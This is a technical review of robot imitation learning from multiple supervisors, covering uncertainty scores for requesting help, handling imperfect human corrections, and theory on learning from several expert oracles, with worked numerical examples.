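IIFL took 18 times as long to train as the ordinary networks and 82 times as long to choose actions. On one graphics processor, choosing actions for 100 robots took half a second, and computing the uncertainty score took another second. Either delay is too long for a robot that has to react ten times a second.

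### Policies that represent several routes directly

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large robot policies now generate actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Such a policy turns random noise into an action. In training, the program draws noise x₀ and a recorded action x₁, picks a point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on the line between them, and teaches the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from that point. In use, the software draws new noise and follows the predicted directions, often for about ten steps. At a fork, the noise drawn determines whether the robot goes above or below the obstacle.

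This has limits too. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove that a policy can give substantial probability to many well-separated modes only if its output changes sharply with the noise. If the output changes smoothly between noise that leads above the obstacle and noise that leads below it, some noise in between leads into the obstacle. In their simulated navigation tasks, a flow policy succeeded at least 99% of the time with two or four routes. With 16 routes, it found all or nearly all of them but succeeded only 47% of the time on one task and 41% on another.

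Researchers disagree about how often robots need several modes. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with ordinary regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow was clearly better only on a few that demand high precision. Replacing the flow policy's action with the mean of 64 samples made little difference. In Push-T, where the robot can push a T-shaped block from either side, success fell from 97% to 95%. If the policy had been choosing between two routes, the mean action should have failed.

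Pan and colleagues think this is because robots' observations are so detailed that two demonstrations rarely pair nearly the same observation with conflicting actions. A policy trained by regression can then learn to go left in one image and right in a slightly different one. Datres and colleagues also found little conflict in standard simulated datasets, which averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per observation.

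Both teams agree that regression fails when the conflict is real. On a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, Datres and colleagues found that regression succeeded 0% of the time, while a policy that had collapsed to just one of the two grasps succeeded 85% of the time. A robot therefore has to commit to one option, but it doesn't need to know them all. *MARS Policy* (2026) likewise treats multimodality as necessary only at certain decision points and keeps the policy deterministic elsewhere.

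Conflicts are probably more common in a fleet than in these benchmarks. If a hundred robots get stuck at the same spot and ten people free them, the pooled data will contain many nearly identical observations with different corrections.

### When such a policy should request help

Diffusion policies still need a score that distinguishes having several correct options from not knowing what to do. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the policy's own training loss. It adds noise to the action the policy has just generated and measures how well the network can remove that noise, averaged over 512 random draws. If the loss is higher than for most of the training data several times in a row, the robot requests help. When going above and going below are both correct, an action that goes above resembles half of the training data, so its loss is still low.

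Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation with one robot that pushed a T-shaped block. They used two expert programs, one that tended to rotate the block clockwise and one that tended to rotate it anticlockwise. All methods used diffusion policies. The table shows how often each method requested help in attempts that would have failed and in those that would have succeeded.

| Method | One expert: failures | One expert: successes | Two experts: failures | Two experts: successes |
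|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | 100% | 89% | 29% | 10% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Diff-DAgger | 83% | 8% | 100% | 48% |

With two experts, ensemble variance missed most failures rather than raising many false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' different plans raised the variance throughout the training data, so the threshold set from those data was too high to detect failures. A fleet with several supervisors would face the same choice between a threshold low enough to trigger wherever the supervisors' plans diverge and one so high that it rarely triggers at all.

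Diff-DAgger caught every failure with two experts but also requested help in almost half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Its threshold may have been lower than in the one-expert test, which could explain part of the increase in unneeded requests. With the same number of demonstrations from the two experts for each method, Diff-DAgger's final policy succeeded 79% of the time from camera images. Plain imitation, which never asks for help, succeeded 71% of the time, and the ensemble method, which asked at the wrong moments, succeeded 59% of the time.

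He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, instead treat forks as a reason to request help. Their software examines the directions in which a diffusion policy would move the robot's hand from nearby positions, and groups these directions into modes. The uncertainty score is the average of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between pairs of modes, plus a weighted term for the spread within each mode. A pair of modes pointing in opposite directions contributes 2, the maximum.

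This makes sense when the routes are equally common in the data but not equally good for the current task. He and colleagues trained a robot to open any of three drawers and then asked for a particular one. A person had to steer for only 8 steps on average to ensure success, compared with 16 under Diff-DAgger. When both ways round an obstacle are good, the same rule would waste a supervisor's time. Whether the robot should ask at a fork therefore depends on whether anyone cares which way it goes, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

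The closest successor to the Jeffreys score is velocity-field disagreement (VFD), by Römer and colleagues. They fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders. For flow policies, they show that the KL divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × ⟨‖u₁ − u₂‖²⟩₁ ds,

where s runs from pure noise (0) to the finished action (1), and u₁ and u₂ are the directions the two policies predict at the same point along the first policy's path. VFD averages both directions of this divergence. For two policies, it therefore approximates half the Jeffreys divergence. If both copies know both ways round the obstacle, they predict similar directions from the same point, and the score stays low.

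Averaged over two simulated benchmarks and a set of real tasks, VFD detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 percentage points above the next best method. On the real robot, it added 89 milliseconds to each decision. A faster version, which replaced the second policy with a randomly perturbed copy of the first, added 29 milliseconds but lowered accuracy on the real tasks from 73% to 68%. These times are hard to compare exactly with IIFL's, which are for 100 robots on older hardware, but VFD needs little enough computation to run on large policies.

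*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second policy. Its method, CoMP, estimates how far the weights in the network's last layer could vary and still fit the training data, then calculates how much the generated action would vary as a result. CoMP keeps the weights fixed through all the steps from noise to action. An earlier method, BayesDiff, in effect treated them as changing independently at each step, so the errors largely cancelled out, and it found only 1/46 of the true variance in a simple test with 100 steps.

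On held-out simulated household tasks, the better version of CoMP classified 79% of attempts correctly, the best result among methods that need only one trained policy. But it took 1.85 seconds per decision, and even the fastest of these methods took half a second. On another benchmark, trained pairs of policies did better. A fleet operator who avoids training a second policy therefore has to accept slower warnings.

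In the fleet benchmark, Shen also uses the diffusion loss to rank the robots waiting for help. But AllegroHand's standard supervisor is a single program, so the diffusion policy's success there is better evidence of a stronger policy than of an ability to handle disagreement between supervisors.

### A bad habit is also a mode

All these policies reproduce whatever modes the data contain. Datta and colleagues therefore assume that every supervisor is optimal or nearly optimal, and leave poor demonstrations (the subject of MEGA-DAgger and ROVE) to later work. If one supervisor in four regularly clips the corner of the obstacle, the Jeffreys score won't detect the error, because both energy models were trained on enough examples of it to agree.

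*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) relaxes the assumption that each correction is exactly right. It also trains an energy-based policy interactively, but treats a correction as evidence for a set of desirable actions instead of a single target. Further corrections in the same state narrow the set. This suits supervisors who intend the same good action but correct imprecisely. It is less clear how it would help when two supervisors pass an obstacle on opposite sides, since their sets might hardly overlap.

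A company could also try to prevent disagreements by training its supervisors to work alike. Gandhi and colleagues developed a method that asks people for demonstrations compatible with the data already collected. Datta and colleagues object that tired or stubborn supervisors may not comply, and that the robot never learns the other correct ways to do the task. The second objection matters most when circumstances change. A robot that has learned only to pass above the obstacle will do well until something blocks that route. A supervisor will then need to show it another route, which half the team could have taught it from the start.

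## MEGA-DAgger and ROVE: supervisors who make mistakes

Averaging the corrections of several supervisors reduces their independent errors but not a bias they all share. If the bias is b and each supervisor adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n corrections has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/n. Suppose a video delay makes everyone oversteer by 3 degrees and σ is 6 degrees. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 6.7 degrees for one correction, 4.2 for four and 3.1 for a hundred. With more than four corrections, the bias accounts for most of the mean squared error.

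Supervisors can easily come to share a bias because they work through the same equipment. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team found that operators needed about 13 seconds to bring a simulated robot hand to a 2 cm target. When the team added a delay of 200 milliseconds, they needed about 26 seconds, because they noticed each overshoot too late and had to move the hand back.

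Biases that differ between people are easier to deal with. If Ana oversteers by 3 degrees and Ben understeers by 3, averaging their corrections removes an error that would remain with any amount of data from Ana alone. But this works only if the policy averages the two. A diffusion or energy-based policy may instead reproduce each habit half the time.

### Keeping the best label in each situation

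*MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) selects among corrections instead of averaging them. The task is a race between two small cars, in which the learner has to overtake an opponent without crashing. Several imperfect experts take turns watching the learner and take over when it gets into trouble, as in human-gated DAgger. The corrections pass through a safety filter and a test for conflicts before they enter the dataset.

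The filter uses h = d² − α², where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and α is the smallest safe distance. (The published formula subtracts the squared distance along one axis instead of adding it, which is probably a misprint.) The safety score compares h in successive time steps:

σₜ = hₜ₊₁ − (1 − γ)hₜ, with γ between 0 and 1.

For example, with α = 0.4 m and γ = 0.5, a car 1 m from a wall has h = 0.84. If it is 0.8 m away one step later, h is 0.48 and the score is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06, which is acceptable. If it is only 0.7 m away, h is 0.33 and the score is −0.09. The car is still outside the safe distance but is approaching the wall too fast. When the score turns negative, the software ends the attempt and deletes its last 70 steps, since the mistake probably began well before the danger. Sirius discards the robot's actions before a takeover for the same reason, but the actions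 deleted here are the expert's.

To find conflicts, the software compares each new observation with those already in the dataset. An observation is a laser scan, a list of distances in all directions. Two scans count as similar if their cosine similarity (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) exceeds 0.95. Within a group of similar scans, the software scores each action by adding the safety score and the car's speed, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The action with the highest total replaces all the others.

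Suppose Ana brakes behind the opponent, scoring 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for speed, while Ben pulls out to pass, scoring 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for speed. Ben's total is 1.4 and Ana's is 1.2, so the method labels both scans with Ben's action. At the next bend, Ana's action may score higher. The method never rates a supervisor as a whole, so it can use someone who is good on straights and poor in corners.

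Sun and colleagues made their five experts by altering a competition-winning program for these cars so that it reversed its steering with a probability of 0.5. The experts differed only in their random seeds. Over five trials, the learned policy collided in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 34.8% for the experts on average and 29.1% for the best expert. It overtook in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 64.9% on average and 70.6% for the best expert. A learned policy can therefore outperform all its experts if they fail in different places, as these five did.

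The filter seems to have contributed most. Sun and colleagues report that MEGA-DAgger improved on human-gated DAgger by about 45% on average, but by only about 15% when human-gated DAgger also had the filter. That 15% could come from the number of experts or from other differences between the methods, because MEGA-DAgger learned from five experts and both versions of human-gated DAgger learned from one. Performance peaked after about 300 training attempts and then declined. Sun and colleagues suspect that bad data kept getting past the filter and accumulating, which would be a serious problem for a fleet that collects data continuously.

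The scoring rule requires someone to know in advance where the obstacles are, how close is too close, how many steps to delete, and that speed means progress and counts as much as safety. All of this can be known for a race, but folding a towel has no equivalent of speed or of distance to a wall. The similarity test also depends on the sensor. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so it treats two scans as identical even if every distance in one is half that in the other, although a car twice as close to everything may need a different action.

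Sun and colleagues leave learned confidence scores for future work. They also ran the policy on a real small-scale car, which safely overtook a slower opponent, but they give no success rates on the car.

### Hesitant takeovers of a humanoid

*ROVE* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) learns such a score from data. The robot is a humanoid with dexterous hands that runs a VLA, and a person can't take over immediately. A supervisor who sees a failure coming pauses the robot. A second person, wearing motion-capture gear and a VR headset, then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before control switches over.

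The match is never exact, the operator can't feel what the robot's hands are touching, and the software that translates human movements into robot movements is imperfect. Even skilled operators therefore often begin by pulling the hand back or fumbling from a position close to failure. Xiao and colleagues call this the adaptation stage, and the progress that follows it the recovery stage. A policy that imitates the whole takeover also learns the hesitation from the adaptation stage.

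ROVE assigns a reward of −1 to nearly every time step, 0 for finishing the task, and −500 when the robot fails while acting alone. It also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. If an operator fumbles for 40 steps during that stage and then needs 150 more to finish the task, the remaining reward is about −690 when the takeover begins and about −150 once the stage is over.

ROVE trains a value function V(s) to predict this remaining reward from the camera image and the instruction. It uses expectile regression, which weights squared errors by 0.7 when the outcome was better than predicted and by 0.3 when it was worse. If half the attempts from some state finish in 100 steps and the other half take 300, ordinary regression would predict the average of all the attempts, including the clumsy ones, which is −200. Expectile regression predicts the value v for which 0.7 × (−100 − v) =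 0.3 × (v + 300), which is −160. This is closer to the better recoveries, without assuming any outcome that nobody has achieved.

The value function then rates each stretch of 16 steps by its advantage:

A = (reward during the 16 steps) + V(state afterwards) − V(state before).

If the value rises from −160 to −130 over the stretch, the advantage is −16 − 130 + 160 = 14. If the operator hovers and the value stays at −160, the advantage is −16, so hesitation gets a low rating without anyone labelling it a mistake.

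ROVE marks the top 30% of stretches as positive and the rest as negative, and trains the policy on both kinds with the mark added to the written instruction. In use, the software computes the movement the policy would make under each mark and steers from the negative one towards the positive one, so bad corrections serve as examples of what to avoid.

V rates states without needing robot actions, so it can also learn from videos of people. Xiao and colleagues recorded 180 videos per task, half of which showed failures. In one example attempt, the value function trained with these videos was less likely to rate a partly wiped whiteboard as nearly finished.

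Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 trials). ROVE also did better on average than three methods that used the same robot's experience. According to the paper, human-gated DAgger, which imitates every correction, produced a policy that did worse on both tasks than the one trained only on demonstrations, though XPENG Robotics' project page for *ROVE* mentions this for only one task.

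Another method, RECAP, also learned a value function but treated everything after the adaptation stage as good. It too did worse than ROVE. The two methods also trained their value functions differently, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from rating the recovery stage.

ROVE still requires advance information about whether each attempt succeeded and when the operator stopped fumbling. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of this timing by placing the penalty at the start of the takeover. Success at wiping was 50%, 30 points below the standard version. But that test also used stretches of 50 steps instead of 16, which by itself lowered success to 65%. Moving the penalty therefore accounts for 15 points, or three trials out of 20. These experiments covered one type of robot and two tasks, while the Learning While Deploying system applies value learning to data from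 a whole fleet.

### Estimating how far to trust a correction

Some recent methods estimate reliability from the corrections themselves. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, measure how much people's actions vary in each state. Their method, SiLRI, requires the policy to stay near the average human action, but allows it to deviate further in states where people's actions vary more. The robot therefore imitates people where they act consistently, and relies more on what it has learned from its own successes and failures where they don't.

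In one task, a real robot arm had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which the operators found difficult. SiLRI reached a 100% success rate after an hour, while human-gated DAgger dropped to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps per attempt and an unskilled one needed 125. Each method was trained once with each operator. SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time on average and human-gated DAgger 63%, and the gap between the two runs was wider for human-gated DAgger.

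The spread among supervisors' corrections is a sensible measure of noise but a poor measure of bias. If a delay makes everyone oversteer by the same 3 degrees, the corrections agree, and SiLRI will keep the robot close to the wrong angle. If half the team passes an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though everyone is correct. ROVE avoids both problems in principle because it evaluates corrections by their outcomes.

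In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of human corrections. Eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, producing about 40,000 time steps of human control, and the researchers rated each action with a value function from a separately trained policy. People's corrections were worse than their demonstrations. People also took over at different times than many simulations assume. The robot's action just before a takeover looked about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress leading up to the takeover had stalled or reversed.

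This matters for the fleet experiments, which used competent programs as supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared how six learning algorithms ranked under real and simulated supervision. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled, and then acted imperfectly, produced the same ranking as real people. Simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random produced rankings that matched less closely. The test covered only six algorithms, and the team had tuned the best-matching supervisor on human data. Still, the rankings of allocation rules in *Fleet-DAgger* might also change with more realistic supervisors.

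Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about where to explore, and gives human actions a bonus in reinforcement learning. The value of a state normally includes the value of what follows, so the bonus would also raise the value of the states just before a takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble so that a human would take over. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. The one with the bonus guides the policy, but it estimates future value using the other, which has no bonus. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

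*GAINS* (2026) addresses inconsistency in when people intervene. Because of slow reactions, fatigue or personal judgement, they may intervene early in one attempt and late in a nearly identical one, so the same robot action can precede different outcomes. GAINS therefore learns the range of possible outcomes instead of a single expected value.

### Steering supervisors instead of filtering them

All these methods repair data after someone has spent time producing it. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, try to get better data in the first place. They start with a policy trained on one proficient operator and score each new action a in state s by its compatibility:

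M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)²/λ, 1) if the state is familiar, and M = 1 if it is not.

Here π(s) is the action the policy would take, λ is a tolerance, and a state counts as familiar if an ensemble of policies agrees on what to do there. With λ = 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives M = 0.75, and a difference of 0.4 or more gives M = 0. New operators may act freely in unfamiliar states but should act as the first operator did in familiar ones.

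Operators first watch five examples. While they demonstrate the task, an indicator shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps have a score of 0, the software rejects the demonstration and shows the three worst stretches next to a similar example from the original data. The table gives the success rates of policies retrained on the additional demonstrations.

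| Task | Original data only | With unguided additions | With filtered unguided additions | With guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut (simulated, 16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer (simulated, 4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Food plating (real arm, 4 people) | 60% | 30% | not run | 85% |

Adding unguided demonstrations made the policy worse on all three tasks, and filtering them afterwards with the same score hardly helped. This is the most direct evidence that steering can do better than filtering. The real-arm result is weaker than it looks because all four people gave their unguided demonstrations first and had more practice by the time they got guidance. The hammer task has the same problem. In the nut task, Gandhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two conditions, and the gain was smaller.

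Datta and colleagues object that the robot never learns the other valid ways of doing the task. Gandhi and colleagues had already conceded much of this. If cereal goes into the bowl before milk in the original data, Gandhi and colleagues' system will push everyone towards cereal first. They restrict their claim to tasks where the choice doesn't matter, and add that a person with a strong preference at least finds out about the conflict and can decide whether to give enough demonstrations to establish that preference.

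They also have evidence against letting the policy represent every style. They tested a mixture density network, which can assign probability to several separate actions, on data from their least compatible operator. Adding five of that operator's hammer demonstrations to the original 25 lowered the network's success rate from 11.3% to 6.7%. A few examples in a second style may be enough to pull the policy away from the first style, but too few for it to learn to complete the task in the second. Datta and colleagues' energy model might do better, and a fleet would collect far more than five examples.

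Datta and colleagues also doubt that supervisors will always comply. Gandhi and colleagues' studies are encouraging on this point, because people adapted after one or two rounds of feedback. But the sessions lasted only five to ten demonstrations, and no participant had to follow a red and green light for a whole shift.

Steering also means that if the first operator has a bad habit, the system teaches it to everyone else. Independent errors that might have cancelled out when averaged then become a shared bias. Feedback about quality avoids this if it doesn't depend on resemblance to one person. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) takes this direction by assessing each attempt and reporting back to the operator during collection.

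### How operators' habits reach the policy

One person's data can make a policy much worse. In Gandhi and colleagues' hammer task, the five demonstrations from the least compatible operator reduced the success rate of their standard policy from 24.7% to 4.0%, and filtering recovered none of the loss. Five demonstrations from another operator raised the rate from 24.7% to 38.0%.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They used recordings from two experienced and two inexperienced operators on two simulated tasks, and compared how many demonstrations each pair had to supply for the same success rate. For placing a square nut on a peg within 25 seconds, it took 62 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to match 40 from the experienced pair, a ratio of 1.55. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. The inexperienced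 operators' main weakness was slowness, and the policies trained on their demonstrations were slow too. For moving a can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61 with a longer limit, so speed explained only part of the difference on that task.

Mixing the two pairs' demonstrations also made them less useful. If each demonstration had been as useful as in an unmixed set, a half-and-half set for the nut task would have needed 49 demonstrations to match 40 from the experienced pair. It needed about 55, or 13% more. With 100 demonstrations and the longer time limit, the mixed set did worse than one from the inexperienced pair alone (47% against 52%). A manager might conclude that each task should have its own small group of operators. However, these figures come from four people giving full demonstrations, and corrections may behave differently.

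Maniformer found that policies on real robots also inherit flaws from their demonstrations. Policies trained on demonstrations with needless detours retained about 90% of the extra distance, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. This fits the difference between bias and noise, since detours are a consistent habit, while tremors largely average out.

A supervisor's correction can also be right but impossible for the robot to learn from, because it depends on something the robot can't see. In one of the team's tests, a block lay outside the robot's view and the operator, who knew where it was, always reached with the nearer arm. The trained robot chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, it chose correctly in all 30 trials. Supervisors standing next to a robot are more likely to give such corrections than remote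 ones who see only its camera images.

Fatigue is less well measured. Operators in the team's device tests worked for about 62 minutes before reporting discomfort with an ordinary screen, but only about 19 minutes with a VR headset like the one ROVE's operators wear. The headset figure excludes two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes, and including them lowers it to about 16. The team recorded when operators became uncomfortable, but not how much worse their corrections became.

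Practice, by contrast, improves performance. Six operators who collected data continuously went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks. A rating from an operator's first week would therefore badly underestimate them by the second month.

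## MAMBA and selective sampling: what theory says about asking several experts

MEGA-DAgger keeps the best of several corrections, but someone has to write the score that ranks them, and each correction takes human time even if the software discards it. Learning theorists have studied both problems. In their usual setting, a learner can ask several experts (also called oracles), who represent the supervisors. No expert is best everywhere, the learner doesn't know in advance who is good at what, and it should ask as few questions as possible. The theorems bound how well the learner can do compared with the experts and how many questions it needs.

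### A benchmark above the best expert

Suppose a robot has to grasp a plug and then insert it into a socket, with a reward of 1 if both steps succeed. Ana is better at grasping and Ben is better at inserting.

| Who controls the robot | Grasp succeeds | Insertion succeeds | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| One of them, picked at random for each step | 75% | 70% | 52.5% |
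| Ana grasps, Ben inserts | 90% | 90% | 81% |

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proposes a benchmark that leads to the last row. Let Vₖ(s) be the expected remaining reward if expert k takes over in state s and finishes the task. The benchmark f(s) is the highest of these values across the experts. Ben has the highest value both before the grasp, where f is 0.54, and once the robot holds the plug, where f is 0.90.

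A natural policy is to copy the expert with the highest value in each state. This can't do worse than the best expert, since copying Ben for one step and then whoever is best is at least as good as copying Ben throughout. But in this example it copies Ben twice and stays at 54%.

Cheng and colleagues' policy looks one step ahead instead. It takes the action a with the largest advantage,

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s),

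where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Grasping as Ana does has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.27, and grasping as Ben does has an advantage of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.54 = 0. The robot therefore grasps like Ana and inserts like Ben.

For any policy, the expected total reward minus f at the start equals the sum of the expected advantages over all steps. In the example, 0.81 − 0.54 = 0.27 + 0. The largest advantage in a state is never negative, so the look-ahead policy does at least as well as the best expert, and better wherever switching experts increases the expected reward.

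It doesn't always find the best combination, because f assumes that a single expert will finish the task after the next step. Suppose there is a third step, and only Ana can do the first and third and only Ben can do the second. Neither can finish alone from the first or second step, so f is zero at both, whether the grasp is good or bad. Cheng and colleagues also give an example in which copying the highest-value expert beats looking ahead.

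### What MAMBA does and guarantees

A real learner doesn't know the values Vₖ. MAMBA, Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, estimates them while it trains:

1. The learner starts the task. At a random moment, a randomly chosen expert takes over and finishes it.
2. The rewards after the takeover update the estimate of that expert's value.
3. The learner does the whole task alone.
4. The software estimates the advantages of the learner's actions, using the highest estimated value in each state as f, and adjusts the policy to make high-advantage actions more likely.

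MAMBA doesn't need a record of the experts' actions, only of the rewards that follow. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how many steps ahead the advantages cover, from one step (λ = 0) to the end of the task (λ = 1). At λ = 1, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

After N rounds, the expected reward of the best policy so far is at least

f(s₀) + Δ − κ − O(β + √(ν/N)).

Here f(s₀) is the benchmark averaged over starting states, and Δ is the total advantage the look-ahead policy would have in the states the learner visits. The loss if the learner's class of policies can't represent the look-ahead policy is κ, while β and ν are the bias and variance of the estimated policy updates. The O means that constant factors are omitted. In the plug example, f(s₀) is 0.54 and Δ is 0.27, so the guarantee approaches 0.81 if the other terms vanish.

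More rounds shrink √(ν/N) but not β, which comes from errors in the value estimates. The estimates have to be accurate for every expert, because f is the maximum over the experts and a single overrated one can determine its value. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in simulations with partly trained networks as experts. Adding weaker experts to the best one helped, but less on the more complex tasks, where the same amount of practice had to cover more value functions.

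### Choosing which expert to try

By choosing at random, MAMBA spends much of the experts' time on measuring the poor ones. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, replace the random choice with an optimistic one. Their algorithm, MAPS, calls the expert with the highest value of

V̂ₖ(s) + √(2H² log(2/δ) / Nₖ(s)).

V̂ₖ(s) is expert k's average result from state s, Nₖ(s) is the number of times expert k has finished the task from s, and δ is the accepted probability of error. H is the number of steps, which is also the largest possible total reward if each step earns at most 1.

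In the plug example the total is at most 1, so 1 replaces H. Suppose Ana has averaged 0.45 over 100 finishes and Ben 0.40 over 25. With δ = 5%, their bonuses are 0.27 and 0.54, so MAPS calls Ben, whose average plus bonus is 0.94 against Ana's 0.72. His bonus shrinks with each call, so if he keeps doing badly, MAPS stops calling him. Since a robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, the practical version replaces the bonus with the disagreement among several value networks.

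A second version, MAPS-SE, also decides when an expert takes over. The learner keeps control until it reaches a state where the bonus of the most promising expert exceeds a threshold, so no expert spends time on states already learned well enough.

To identify the best of K experts in a state, MAPS needs on the order of K + Σᵢ (H²/Δᵢ²) log(K/δ) visits, where Δᵢ is the gap between the best expert's value and expert i's (for the best expert, the gap to the runner-up). Liu and colleagues overstate the saving over random choice when they conclude that it is a factor of about K. Their bound for random choice is K times the second term, but the last inequality in their proof already holds after K(H²/Δ²) log(K/δ) visits, where Δ is the smallest gap. If all gaps are equal, this is no more than MAPS needs.

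MAPS needs far fewer visits than random choice when most experts are clearly worse than the best one. With ten experts, a runner-up 0.1 behind the best and the other eight 0.5 behind, MAPS needs about 230 visits and random choice about 1,000 (taking H as 1 and leaving out the logarithm). A company whose supervisors all perform about equally well would gain little from MAPS.

In simulations with three experts of different quality per task, MAPS outperformed both MAMBA and the best expert on three of four control tasks. On a running task, MAPS soon called mostly the good expert, while MAMBA kept calling all three about equally often. MAPS-SE did even better on that task, but its threshold needs careful tuning because the theoretical value depends on the unknown gaps.

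Both algorithms depend on having a good expert to follow. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticises them for this and adds the learner's own policy to the set of experts. The learner can then improve on its own policy in states where it already outperforms the original experts.

### Asking only when the answer could change the action

MAMBA and MAPS need to observe rewards, but the method in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) does not. The learner acts on its own and may ask an expert at any step what to do. The expert's answers are noisy, but the most likely answer in each state is the action the learner should take.

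The margin in a state is the probability of the expert's most likely answer minus that of the second most likely. The learner estimates it with a model from a known class F, and also computes an uncertainty Δ(x), the largest difference in state x between its current model and any other model in F that fits the past answers about as well. It asks if

estimated margin ≤ 2γ Δ(x),

where γ is a constant that depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities.

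With two actions, the rule is to ask whenever some plausible model rates the other action as more likely. Suppose the learner estimates that the expert would say "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30%, a difference of 0.4. If the true difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, left is more likely under every plausible model, so the learner doesn't ask. If it could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9, right is more likely under some of them, so the learner asks.

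Sekhari and colleagues prove two bounds for T attempts of H steps each. The first is on the regret, which is the reward the learner loses over all attempts compared with always taking the expert's most likely action. The second is on the number of questions. For a model trained with squared error, and up to constants and logarithms, they are:

regret ≤ H Σₕ Tₕ(ε) + (H/ε²) Σₕ Rₕ

questions ≤ H Σₕ Tₕ(ε) + (H/ε²) Σₕ Rₕ dₕ

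Both hold for every margin ε, so one can use whichever gives the smallest result. The other symbols are:

- Tₕ(ε) is the number of attempts in which the expert's margin at step h would be at most ε if the robot had followed the expert's most likely actions from the start.
- Rₕ is the extra loss from having to learn the model for step h as the data arrive. For a finite class F, it is about log|F|.
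- dₕ is the eluder dimension, roughly the longest series of states in which the answers so far still leave the next one open. For a linear model, it is about the number of parameters.

For other losses, a constant multiplies the second term in both bounds.

If H = 10, Rₕ = 10, dₕ = 5 and the expert's margin always exceeds 0.5, the first term is zero, the regret is at most about 4,000 and the learner asks at most about 20,000 questions. Neither bound grows with T, apart from the logarithms. Over 100,000 attempts, the learner would ask at no more than about 2% of its million steps. If the margin were only 0.25, both bounds would be four times as high.

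This is encouraging for a fleet, since a hundred robots share one set of answers. However, the algorithm updates its model after every answer, and robots that act at the same time would ask many near-identical questions before the first answer arrived. ASA tries to avoid this same redundancy.

The margin matters only in states the expert's own best actions would lead to. Earlier analyses would have needed the expert to be confident in every state the learner reached. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who is usually sure what to do on an ordinary trip but perhaps not in an emergency.

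Forks are a serious problem for this method. If the expert goes above an obstacle half the time and below it the other half, the margin is zero. No number of answers will settle which is more likely, so the learner would ask every time. If every attempt passes the fork, the first term is at least H × T, the total number of steps, and the bounds guarantee nothing.

### Asking several experts at once

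In the extension to M experts, the learner sends each question to all of them and combines their answers with a rule known in advance, such as a majority vote among all experts or only among those whose margin is large enough. The benchmark for the learner is the combined policy, which may be much better than any one expert.

This takes a lot of human time. The second term in each bound now sums over the experts, so with five similar experts the limit on questions can be five times as high. All five experts answer each question, which makes up to 25 times as many answers as with one expert.

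Sekhari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Each expert acted perfectly when the cart's distance from the centre was within one range, and at random otherwise. When there were two or more experts, none could do the task alone. The learner asked all of them and followed the one whose predicted answer had the largest margin. For the same number of questions, it did better than a learner that asked at every step.

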